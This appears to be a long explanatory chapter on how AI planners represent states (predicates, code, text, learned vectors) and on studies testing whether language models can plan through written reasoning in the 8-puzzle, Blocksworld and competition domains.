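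A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a goal state, and the best plan has the lowest total cost. This definition assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the planner can see the whole state.

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and a gap on a three-by-three board. A state is an arrangement of the tiles, an action slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, each move counts as 1, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. The tiles and gap can be arranged in 9! = 362,880 ways, but only half are reachable from any given start. Each move swaps the gap with a tile and, if the squares are coloured like a chessboard, takes the gap to a square of the other colour. The number of swaps so far must therefore be even when the gap is on its starting colour and odd otherwise. Half of all arrangements break this rule, which leaves 181,440 reachable states.

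We can also count the sequences of 20 moves that start with the gap in the centre. The first move takes the gap to the middle of a side, in one of four ways. Each pair of moves after that brings it back to the middle of a side, in one of eight ways (four through the centre and two through each neighbouring corner). After nine such pairs, the last move has three options, so there are 4 × 8⁹ × 3 = 1,610,612,736 sequences.

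A planner that recognises repeated positions needs to examine at most 181,440 states. One that treats every sequence of moves as a new state has 1.6 billion sequences to consider at 20 moves, and eight times as many at 22. Forbidding it to undo its last move cuts the number of 20-move sequences to 125,152. But the hardest positions are about 30 moves from the goal, and at that length the rule still allows about 31 million sequences, 170 times the number of states.

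Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* that language-model agents typically append every observation and action to the prompt and use the whole record as the state. This record is sufficient because the agent discards nothing, but it makes each history a new state. Two routes to the same 8-puzzle position produce different prompts, and the model has to work out that they describe the same board.

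### A heuristic from an easier puzzle

In the 8-puzzle, a tile may slide from one square to another if the squares are adjacent and the second one is empty. If we drop the second condition, tiles can pass through one another, and each tile needs as many moves as the number of rows plus the number of columns it is away from its goal square. The sum of these moves for all eight tiles is called the Manhattan distance.

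Every solution to the real puzzle also solves the easier one, so the easier puzzle's shortest solution cannot be longer than the real puzzle's. The Manhattan distance therefore never overestimates the number of moves remaining. Wentworth described the same method when he ignored the walls of a maze.

Take this position, where the dot is the gap:

```
1 5 2
4 · 3
7 8 6
```

The goal has 1 2 3 in the top row, 4 5 6 in the middle row, and 7 8 and the gap in the bottom row. Tiles 2, 3, 5 and 6 are each one square from their goal positions and the other tiles are already in place, so the Manhattan distance is 4.

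### Two search algorithms

A* (pronounced "A star") searches for the cheapest route to a goal. For each state it has reached, it adds the cost so far, g, to the heuristic estimate of the remaining cost, h. It keeps a list of the states that it has reached but not yet explored, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the state with the lowest g + h off the list.
2. If it is a goal state, stop.
3. Otherwise, apply each legal action to find the next states.
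4. Discard any state already reached at the same or a lower cost, and add the rest to the list.

In the position above, sliding the 5 down puts it on its goal square, so g is 1, h is 3 and the total is 4. Each of the other three moves takes a tile further from its goal square, for a total of 6. A* therefore explores the position with the 5 in place. One of the moves from there would slide the 5 back up, but A* discards the result because it has already reached that position. Sliding the 2 left, the 3 up and then the 6 up solves the puzzle, and the total stays at 4 after each move. A* explores four positions, although there are 96 possible sequences of four moves. Because the heuristic never overestimates, no solution is shorter than the first one A* takes off the list.

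Monte Carlo tree search is more common in games such as Go, where the planner has a limited time to choose one good move and cannot search all the way to the end. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each pass through the tree has four stages:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow promising moves until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree.
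2. Expansion: add that position.
3. Evaluation: estimate how good it is, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or by asking a neural network.
4. Backup: use the result to update the average score of every move on the path.

A common rule for selection picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) ÷ n(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the move's average score so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move there, and c is a constant. Suppose that after 100 visits, one move has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and another has averaged 0.5 over 10. With c = 1, their values are 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second move next, because its average is less certain. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

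A* and Monte Carlo tree search both need a list of the legal actions, the next state after each one and an estimate of how good a state is. A* also needs a goal test and a way to tell whether two states are the same. Monte Carlo tree search can run without that comparison, but it then repeats some work. Neither algorithm depends on how states are represented. The same A* program can solve the 8-puzzle from a list of digits, a set of logical facts or a list of learned numbers, as long as other code supplies these operations.

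### Predicates and programs

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a state as a collection of facts. The facts use predicates, which are properties or relations that a designer has named in advance. In the 8-puzzle, the facts might include "tile 5 is at square 2" and "square 5 is empty". Each action's description lists the facts that must hold before the action and the facts it changes. A tile can slide from a to b, for instance, only if it is at a, b is empty, and a and b are adjacent.

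Since a planner can read these conditions, it can derive a heuristic automatically by dropping one of them. Dropping "b must be empty" produces the Manhattan distance. PDDL therefore makes it possible to write one planner for many problems, though Agostinelli and Soltani note that such planners often fail on Rubik's cube.

The main difficulty is choosing the predicates, which people usually do by hand. *ExoPredicator* (2025) describes a way to learn them as short Python programs that each check an observation for one yes-or-no feature. It notes that the right predicates depend on the tasks the robot will face. A robot that makes tea may need to know whether the kettle is full. If no predicate records this, searching for longer will not help it avoid boiling an empty kettle.

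Ordinary program code can express more complicated rules. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent called TheoryCoder that plays grid-world games. A language model writes its transition model, a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. One of the games, *Baba Is You*, lets the player change the rules by pushing words together. When TheoryCoder lined up the words "rock is flag", its function predicted that the rock would stay a rock, but the game turned it into a flag. TheoryCoder then showed the language model the predicted and actual results and asked it to revise the function.

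TheoryCoder plans at two levels. A PDDL planner first makes a rough plan from general actions such as "move to" and "push to". A breadth-first search then uses the Python function to find the key presses for each step, trying all sequences of one move, then all sequences of two, and so on. The rough plan keeps each search short.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that code is easier to correct than a neural network, because a programmer or a language model can change one rule after a single surprise and leave the others alone. Finding the right program is hard because there are far too many possible programs to try. They regard a language model's code-writing as an amortised form of this search. If the program contains a wrong rule, it makes the same wrong prediction every time. A planning search may then find a plan that works only because of the error, such as a route through a wall that the program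 treats as open, and the agent will discover this only when it tries the plan.

### States in words

Free text can describe almost anything, but a language model may handle one description much better than another with the same content. *State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the puzzle has only 27 states and can be solved in seven moves. The score was the share of disks on the goal peg at the end.

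Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.67 when the prompt described the pegs in sentences, 0.27 when it used a labelled list for each peg, and 0.22 when it used a grid of numbers. The grid marked empty places with −1, which some models treated as a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small reasoning model, scored higher with labelled lists than with sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant.

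Wong and colleagues also replaced the full history with a running summary that the model wrote itself. This usually helped in the Tower of Hanoi, where only the current position matters. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, improved from 0.81 to 0.98. In other games the results were mixed. Some summaries left out distances that the model needed, and others wrongly recorded that the model had picked up an object, after which it sometimes stopped early.

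The researchers then gave some models an exact summary of the Tower of Hanoi position, taken from the simulator, to separate the effects of bad summaries from those of bad decisions. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the exact one. Errors in its summaries therefore explain part of its poor performance, but it still often failed with a short, accurate description of the state.

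Text also makes it harder for a search program to recognise repeated states. "Peg B is empty" and "there is nothing on peg B" describe the same situation, but a program that compares the two strings will treat them as different. Requiring a fixed format avoids this but loses some of the flexibility that made text attractive.

### States as learned vectors

When states arrive as images, it may be impractical to write down predicates or rules. A neural network called an encoder can instead turn each image into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A second network takes a vector and an action and predicts the next vector. A planner can apply this second network repeatedly to predict where a sequence of actions would lead. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes planners that do this and score each candidate plan from its last predicted vector and the goal's vector.

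Small prediction errors can build up over a long sequence. They also make it hard to recognise repeated states, because two routes to the same position may produce slightly different vectors. Agostinelli and Soltani deal with both problems by rounding every number in the vector to 0 or 1. This removes any error smaller than 0.5 at each step, and two states count as the same if all their bits match.

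DeepCubeAI learned from images of four puzzles, using records of random moves. For Rubik's cube, it had 300,000 recorded moves and learned to represent each state with 400 bits. Over test sequences of 10,000 random moves, the rounded model accumulated no error on any puzzle. An otherwise identical model without rounding drifted badly on the cube but not on the other three puzzles, where each move changes much less of the picture.

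DeepCubeAI also learns a heuristic, which it uses in a variant of A*. It solved all 1,000 test cubes with this search, but none when it took the best move according to the heuristic at each step without looking further ahead.

| Puzzle | Solved without search | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube | 0% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 41.9% | 100% |
| IceSlider (sliding on ice to a target) | 46.0% | 100% |
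| DigitJump (jumping the number of squares shown) | 90.0% | 100% |

The two columns compare an amortised optimiser with a hybrid that uses the same learned knowledge but adds direct optimisation. Search raised the success rate on the cube from 0% to 100%. It helped much less on DigitJump, where the learned estimates were already good enough to solve most levels. The hybrid's cube solutions were not always the shortest, averaging 22.85 moves compared with 20.67 for a specialised program that finds optimal solutions.

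Unlike predicates, learned vectors can also become useless if training rewards only accurate prediction of the next vector, because the encoder can then map every image to the same vector. Every prediction would be correct, but the vectors would not distinguish one state from another. DeepCubeAI prevents this by training another network to reconstruct the image from the bits.

In *Discrete World Models via Regularization*, Bizzaro and Serafini (2026) prevent it without reconstructing images. Their training method rewards bits that vary from state to state and are independent of one another, and it encourages each action to change only a few bits. In one experiment, they encoded pictures of the 8-puzzle, with handwritten digits as tiles, in 64 bits, although 18 would be enough to give each of the 181,440 states its own code.

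A simple probe could read 93% of the squares correctly from these bits, and 86% after the model had predicted one move ahead. When Bizzaro and Serafini stopped rewarding bits for varying, accuracy fell to 12%, which is about chance. Even 86% is low for planning, because if errors on different squares were independent, the whole board would be right only about a quarter of the time after a single move. However, the probe may miss information stored in a more complicated form. The researchers also did not test the model with a search.

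MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari video games, uses rewards to keep its vectors informative. One network turns the current observation into a vector. Another takes a vector and an action and predicts the next vector and the immediate reward. A third takes a vector and predicts the value, which is how well the game is likely to go from there, and the policy, which is how promising each move is. Training adjusts the networks so that, after several imagined moves, the predicted rewards, values and policies match those from real games and from MuZero's own searches, without requiring the vector to show what the board looks like.

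MuZero represents states as vectors and plans with Monte Carlo tree search. This search method suits vectors because it doesn't need to check whether two of them represent the same position. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuZero may owe part of its success to this compressed model. They also argue that MuZero generalises less well because it does not explicitly represent how objects affect one another.

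The four types of representation each have a different weak point:

| Representation | What it keeps | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates | The facts that its designer listed | Choosing the predicates | The plan depends on a fact that nobody listed |
| Program code | Any rule that a program can express | Finding the right program | A wrong rule makes the same wrong prediction every time |
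| Free text | Anything that words can describe | Tokens for each state | Omissions, false statements and several wordings for one state |
| Learned vectors | Whatever training makes useful | Many recorded actions | Errors build up, or all states get the same vector |

### Which details can a state leave out?

A route planner can ignore the colour of the car. Grouping states that differ only in such details is called state abstraction. Formally, a function φ maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s), and several states may share one abstract state. How coarse φ can be depends on what the planner needs to preserve.

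Under the strictest standard, two states can share an abstract state only if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to the same abstract states with the same probabilities. The planner can then predict the future using only abstract states. A looser standard, Q*-irrelevance, requires only that each action has the same Q* value in both states, where Q* is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The loosest, π*-irrelevance, requires only that the same action is best in both.

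The neighbour who drives to the station from habit can manage with the loosest abstraction, because she only needs to know which way to turn at each junction. That would not help her predict what would happen if she turned the other way, or find her way to a different destination. A planner needs the strictest abstraction, or something close to it, because it works out the results of actions it may never take. Finding out which abstraction a language model encodes could therefore help to show whether it has what it needs to plan.

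*Do LLMs Build World Representations* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) introduces a text-based task designed for this purpose. The model controls an agent that moves along a row of containers and picks up or puts down objects until they match a target arrangement. In one example, the agent has to collect a letter and a key, and move a beer to a crate. The agent is standing at the basket that holds the letter.

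| Abstraction | What it keeps in this example |
|---|---|
| None (the full state) | Everything, including the names of the containers |
| Preserves predictions | The agent's position and the location of every object, now and in the target arrangement |
| Preserves Q* values | The agent's position, the objects it can reach or is holding, the containers it still has to visit and the next object to handle |
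| Preserves the best action | The next object is the letter, and it is in this container |

The differences between the rows matter because earlier experiments could not distinguish them. Other researchers had trained a small transformer on records of Othello games and shown that a probe could recover the board from its hidden states. Li and colleagues point out that the legal moves in Othello reveal most of the board. A network that learned only what it needed to predict legal moves would therefore encode nearly the whole board, so the result does not show that the transformer had learned a general model of the game.

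### What do language models encode?

Li and colleagues first tested whether the models could do the task. With only worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters reached the target in 3% of cases and Mistral in 2%. After fine-tuning on a training set of 50,000 problems, Llama 2 reached it in 88% of cases and Mistral in 92%. The solutions took between two and six actions. The researchers then trained probes on the last hidden state before each action and measured how much better the probes did than guesses based on how common each answer was.

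Models that did the task reasonably well, through fine-tuning or more advanced pre-training, tended to keep information related to the goal and lose the more general description of the world. Models that performed near chance preserved none of the abstractions well. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models which details matter for the next few actions, without giving them a full representation of the containers.

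This is an early result from small models and short plans, and it has another possible explanation. The last hidden state has to contain information about the next action, because the model uses it to write that action, but it doesn't have to contain the location of every object, because the model can attend to the part of the prompt that lists those locations. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that their coding model reread its task list in this way. A weak result from a probe at one token therefore does not show that the model lacks the information.

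*Belief state transformers* (Langford, 2025) describes a transformer design that tries to gather this information in one place. It adds a second network that reads text backwards from the end. Given many combinations of a beginning and an ending, the system learns to predict the tokens next to the gap between them. Langford reports a theorem that the output of the forward-reading network then converges to all the information needed to predict the rest of the text. That would be the kind of state a planner needs, and Langford says a compact one is new for transformers.

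Later studies examine whether models use what they encode. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models have difficulty using representations formed from the prompt, and suggests that written reasoning may offer another route. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) finds that a few examples can lead models to use such representations. If both are right, a model may have a usable description of the states but need a suitable prompt to use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that tracking an Othello board does not guarantee success in the wider world, which is noisy and not divided into a fixed set of squares.

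Chittepu and colleagues asked how much of the history an agent needs. They kept the language model fixed (GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI) and searched for a short Python program to update a compact state after each step. The model then saw this state instead of the history. Another copy of the model proposed and revised the programs, and the search favoured short states that kept at least 90% of the original success rate. This requirement is even looser than preserving the best action, because the agent may act differently as long as it succeeds about as often.

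In one family of simulated household tasks, which involved finding an object and putting it somewhere, the program kept the agent's location, the places it had searched, the target's location, what the agent was holding and the current phase of the task. The average input fell from 281 tokens to 82, and the success rate fell from 100% to 96%. Across all ten families of household and science tasks, the researchers found no systematic difference in success. The input shrank by up to 71%, but by only 7% in a household task with two objects, and in a science task about forces the learned state was slightly longer than the history. Some of these tasks may need more information, or the search may have missed a shorter state.

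Deleting most of the history did little harm to the agent's success on many tasks, but this does not show that the agent planned with the compact state. A list of places already searched would help an agent that worked out the consequences of each action, and it would also help one that simply went to the next place on a familiar route.

### Do states have to fit into tokens?

In *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning*, the pseudonymous researcher jylin04 suggests that whether these models can do model-based planning (planning with a transition model) may depend on how complex the states are, and in particular on whether they can be represented compactly in tokens. The post summarises a report of about 40 pages, and researchers could in principle compare the report's definition of this ability with what happens inside a trained model. However, jylin04 acknowledges that the report does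 not fully define two of its concepts, "efficient planning" and "sufficiently convoluted" tasks.

jylin04 concludes, mainly from existing benchmarks, that language models up to GPT-4 probably could not plan more than a trivial number of steps, even with very simple states. Reasoning models up to o1, which OpenAI released in late 2024, probably could not do so with relatively simple states. Both conclusions are tentative because, as jylin04 warns, the benchmarks measure this kind of planning imperfectly. They are also weak evidence about the several generations of models released since.

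The older models' failures also do not show that the size of the state was the obstacle. If a model cannot plan even when the state is very simple, something else is holding it back. Wong and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi results suggest the same, because some models failed with a state that fits in less than a line of text.

The argument about tokens is more persuasive as a claim about what larger models could do. A model can use its chain of thought as working memory, writing down a state, then an action, then the next state. jylin04 therefore thinks scaled-up language models could plausibly do model-based planning, but inefficiently, and that having to write out intermediate states may be one bottleneck.

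DeepCubeAI's searches give a rough idea of how many tokens a model would need to write out every state in a search. A Rubik's cube has 54 coloured stickers, so a model could write one position in about 54 tokens. DeepCubeAI generated about 200,000 positions for an average cube, and writing them all down would take nearly 11 million tokens. An IceSlider state is slightly larger, with 64 squares, but DeepCubeAI generated only about 32 states per puzzle. Writing those down would take about 2,000 tokens, which is short for a modern chain of thought.

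Compact states are therefore not enough if the search has to examine too many of them. A language model could examine fewer states by using a better heuristic, or use fewer tokens by writing only what changed between states. It could also do part of the look-ahead inside its forward passes, as in the networks that Ma and Sojoudi constructed, or have an ordinary program keep the list of states.

Some states may not have a compact description in words. A robot folding a wet towel would need to know the position of every crease, which a photograph can show more easily than a paragraph. jylin04 leaves open whether important tasks require such states, and whether language models can plan efficiently. For many of the household tasks that Chittepu and colleagues tested, a few hundred tokens or fewer were enough, but the simulator had turned the household into text before the agent saw it.

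## Can a language model plan by writing out its reasoning?

A language model that can describe a state in text can also write down the states its actions would lead to, reject some of them and go back to others. It would then be planning in its chain of thought instead of inside a forward pass. Two studies that first appeared in November 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether this works. One found that no model could reliably solve the 8-puzzle, and the other that the best models rivalled specialised planning programs. Neither study let the models use code or outside planners, and both tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

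### Text as working memory

Writing out its reasoning lets a model run more layers in sequence than the fixed number in one forward pass, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. A model with 62 layers that writes 1,000 tokens runs through 62,000 layers one after another. However, only the written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so the model has to write out a long calculation in small steps.

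In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) suggest that language models may be bad at updating an internal state but good at updating an external one, the text in their context. They also describe theoretical work showing that a language model that keeps reading and writing text can in principle carry out any computation. Even networks with random parameters can have this capacity, so it is little help in predicting what a trained model will do with a particular puzzle.

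Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, shows what the text has to hold. Lettered blocks stand in stacks on a table. The planner may move any block with nothing on top of it, either to the table or onto another such block. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and D is on E. The goal is to have A on C, C on D, and E on B. A written search might go like this, in a format adapted from Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*:

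```
Start      A on B on C;  D on E
1          A to table:   A;  B on C;  D on E
1.1        B to table:   A;  B;  C;  D on E
1.1.1      C onto D:     A;  B;  C on D on E
           E is buried and has to move. Back to 1.1.
1.1.2      D to table:   A;  B;  C;  D;  E
1.1.2.1    E onto B:     A;  C;  D;  E on B
1.1.2.1.1  C onto D:     A;  C on D;  E on B
Last move  A onto C:     A on C on D;  E on B.  Goal.
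```

The move in line 1.1.1 puts C on D, as the goal requires, but E cannot move until C comes off again, so the model goes back to line 1.1 and tries a second candidate. It can reread the state from that line, so it doesn't need to have kept it in its hidden states. Each new line takes little calculation, since the model only has to copy the stacks and move one block.

When a model writes out its reasoning, one wrong line can spoil everything after it. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects a mistake will complete 100 moves without an error about 90% of the time, but 1,000 moves only about 37% of the time. Long records also make it harder for the model to find the relevant line. Futuhi and Sturtevant cite Searchformer, a language model trained on records of A* searches. It did worse on harder problems, which had longer records.

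### Prompting a model to search

The worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt usually lead straight to the answer. Sel and colleagues instead wrote examples that included wrong turns and backtracking, and restated the current state along the way. Their method, AoT+, extends the earlier Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT), whose examples showed a search but did not regularly restate the state.

On Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 35% of problems with ordinary chain-of-thought examples, 45% with Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT) and 82% with AoT+. People solve about 78%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters solved 25%, 35% and 77% respectively, but the version with 8 billion parameters solved only 3% to 5% with all three. The format therefore helps only models that are already fairly capable.

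The wrong turns did not have to be sensible. Sel and colleagues made some examples by mixing random steps from failed attempts with the end of a successful one. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the success rate was 70% with these examples and 71% with carefully written ones. Since the choice of wrong turns hardly mattered, restating the state probably explains most of GPT-4's improvement from 45% to 82%.

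Backtracking is useful partly because a model's first choice may be one of its worst. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) gave models 64 random numbers from a bell curve and asked them to continue the list. When the true average was 10, the first number Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct added averaged −1.9, but later numbers settled close to the true average. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct showed a smaller bias of the same kind.

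Yan and colleagues argue that a model is uncertain when it continues text written by someone else, so it relies at first on general expectations, and that it becomes more certain as it adds its own text. If so, starting from 64 numbers that the model generated itself should reduce the bias. For Llama, this significantly reduced the bias at three of the seven averages tested and made it worse at two. For Qwen, it made no significant difference. The evidence that early choices can be biased is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

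These experiments did not involve puzzles, where an early bias could do more damage. A bad first move in a puzzle changes every position that follows, while one bad number in a list leaves the rest intact. A model that never backtracks has to keep the bad move and plan the rest of its solution from there.

### The 8-puzzle without tools

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models the same 50 solvable 8-puzzles, ten at each of five difficulty levels. One prompt gave only the rules. A second added three worked examples that restated the board after every move. A third used the same three boards to demonstrate an AoT search guided by the Manhattan distance. The models had one attempt at each puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes. A solution did not have to be the shortest, but an illegal move or a repeated board ended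 the attempt.

| Model | Rules only | Worked examples | AoT search examples | Best result after feedback | Legal moves supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | About 8% | 22% | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | Below 8% | Below 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed mainly by making illegal moves. In one attempt, three of its first eight moves slid a tile diagonally. It ended up with a written board on which only the 7 and the 8 were in the wrong places. That board cannot be solved, because it is in the half of the arrangements that legal moves cannot reach. Gemini then backtracked sensibly. It tried several continuations, detected when it had returned to an earlier board, and started again from a different point.

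After a failure, a model received up to three more attempts, starting from the last legal position it had reached. It got either no other help, an explanation of what had gone wrong, or that explanation plus the length of the shortest solution. With AoT examples and the most detailed feedback, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. Its successful runs took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens, and they used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough.

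More information did not always help. GPT-5-Thinking did steadily worse as the feedback became more detailed when its prompt contained the ordinary worked examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini reached their best score, 18%, with no explanation. For those two models, the benefit seems to have come from more attempts and an accurate board to start from.

In the last test, a program listed the legal moves, the model chose one, and the program updated the board and prompted it again. No model solved any puzzle within the 50-move limit. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of them, and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini more often used all 50 moves. It made about 47 legal moves per puzzle but reduced the Manhattan distance by only about six.

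Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they are told which moves are legal. But this test also removed most of the models' written memory. They had to reply with a single number, and each prompt showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. A model could not carry a plan from one move to the next or see which boards it had already visited, so it could easily return to the same boards. DeepCubeAI likewise solved no Rubik's cubes without its search. The result is therefore good evidence that the models choose single moves badly, but weak evidence about how well they plan in a long chain of thought.

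### Long plans in Blocksworld

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's plans were as short as possible. The paper tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems in which the model had to build a tower from blocks buried in other stacks. The prompt listed facts such as "b34 is on b3" in a shuffled order, so the model had to work out how the blocks were stacked.

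In one of the easier problems, b3 had to go on top of b16. Seven blocks covered b3 and three covered b16. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, lifting it and putting it down. Placing b3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 steps. In general, when each stack contains at most one block needed for the new tower, the shortest plan has

2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2 × (number of tower blocks − 1)

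steps. The formula let the researchers check plans that were too long for an optimal planner to find in the time allowed.

| Blocksworld problems | Tested | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block under an increasingly tall stack | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| More stacks, taller stacks and more tower blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| One tower block in every stack | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Two tower blocks in every stack | 50 | 18 | 5 |

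The study's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for the last two sets, but the appendix lists the lower counts shown here. On the first two sets, Gemini 3 Pro either found a shortest plan or failed, and its longest valid plan had 619 steps.

Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the first three sets as problems about nodes and links in a graph, without mentioning blocks or tables. Gemini 3 Pro solved 14, 14 and 13 of these, almost as many as before. One of its graph plans had 1,284 steps, the fewest possible. But it made more mistakes on easy graph problems, including the 22-step one. The model can therefore apply the method without the familiar words, though less reliably.

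The short plans are weaker evidence of search than they appear. In the first three sets, every covering block has to go to the table, and the order of the tower determines the remaining moves. A model that follows this routine correctly gets a shortest plan without comparing alternatives. When every stack contains two tower blocks, the routine wastes moves because some blocks could go straight onto the new tower. Gemini 3 Pro's valid plans on these problems were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model was repeatedly using a pattern.

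The length of the reasoning is also good evidence that the model works through the plan in order, using text as working memory. Successful runs used about 47 reasoning tokens for every step of the shortest plan, so a 100-step plan took about 4,700 tokens and a 500-step plan about 23,500. A search through many alternatives would usually need more tokens per step as plans got longer.

### Frontier models against classical planners

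*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a wider range of problems, with 45 new ones generated in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban, elevators and deliveries. The models received the problems in PDDL and had one attempt at each. A separate program checked the plans, and any valid plan counted. The researchers also replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner but removes clues for a language model.

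| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

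The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core, with 8 GiB of memory. The language models needed large clusters of specialised chips and far more energy, so the comparison measures how many problems each system solved within its own limits. Unlike the language models, the planners can guarantee a shortest plan when configured to do so.

The results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts, while the best classical planner solved 38. The best planner did better in Sokoban, solving 22 problems to Gemini's 15, and in Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles on another planet, solving 34 to Gemini's 16. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do particularly well where the same pattern of actions repeats.

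### Why do the verdicts differ?

Much of the progress over time came from newer models. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved 0 problems and GPT-5 solved 205. This also helps to explain why jylin04's tentative verdict on models up to o1 was so negative. It cannot explain why the 8-puzzle study and the competition study disagree, because the same models did much worse on the 8-puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 45% of the competition problems and at most 2% of the 8-puzzles on its first attempt. GPT-5 solved 57% of the competition problems and, with its best prompt, 30% of the 8-puzzles. None of these studies tested Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 8-puzzle, so the low scores may not apply to newer models.

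The token budgets were also similar. The 8-puzzle study allowed 64,000 tokens per response. Corrêa and colleagues set no limit of their own, but Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached a built-in limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. These budgets probably restrict the longest plans, since a plan of 1,284 steps would take about 60,000 tokens at 47 tokens per step. But limited token budgets cannot explain an illegal move early in an 8-puzzle, or Gemini 3 Pro's failure on the 22-step graph problem.

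Familiar names help models plan, though they help the newest models less. Random names cut GPT-5's total by 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised Sokoban, Blocksworld and two other domains from their structure alone, so seeing similar problems in training may still have helped it. But in the four domains it never recognised, random names only lowered its total from 141 to 134. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the 8-puzzle scores, because the 8-puzzle is a textbook example that must appear many times in the training text.

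The difficulty of keeping track of the state explains more. In Blocksworld, a model can put blocks on the table and ignore them until it needs them. In the 8-puzzle, moving one tile into place often disturbs others, so an error about one square soon leads to an illegal move. Models improved when they restarted from an accurate board, which supports this explanation, as does the effect of restating the state in AoT+.

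However, an accurate state is not enough for good planning. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 questions about planning problems to small open models from the Qwen, Gemma 4 and Granite families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some questions were about a single step, such as which actions are possible or what state an action leads to. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether a state can be reached or which facts must become true in every successful plan.

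Two separate abilities best explained the pattern of answers: handling single steps and reasoning about the whole problem. A model often needs both. The statistical model multiplies the probabilities of success at each, so a language model with a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second would answer correctly 18% of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files in which to record unexplored states, visited states and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup, overall accuracy was no better than with a chain of thought.

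This suggests that the studies differ partly in how much search their problems require. GPT-5-Thinking's successful 8-puzzle runs used about 3,600 tokens for each move of the shortest solution, while Gemini 3 Pro used 47 tokens per step in Blocksworld. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the 8-puzzle figure includes repeated attempts. Still, we would expect a gap of this size if Blocksworld allows a simple routine and the 8-puzzle requires trying alternatives. The results in Spanner and Sokoban support the same explanation, since Sokoban requires a planner to look ahead before each push.

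### Is a written search a real search?

Training text contains many examples of people trying things and changing their minds. A model could reproduce the style of this text without doing the reasoning. In the Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote what looked like a solution for the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 5. Its steps were 5 + 5 = 10, 10 × 2 = 20 and 20 + 4 = 24, which are all correct arithmetic, but it had no 4 to use. It then gave the answer as ((5 + 5) × 2) + 1 = 24, although that expression equals 21.

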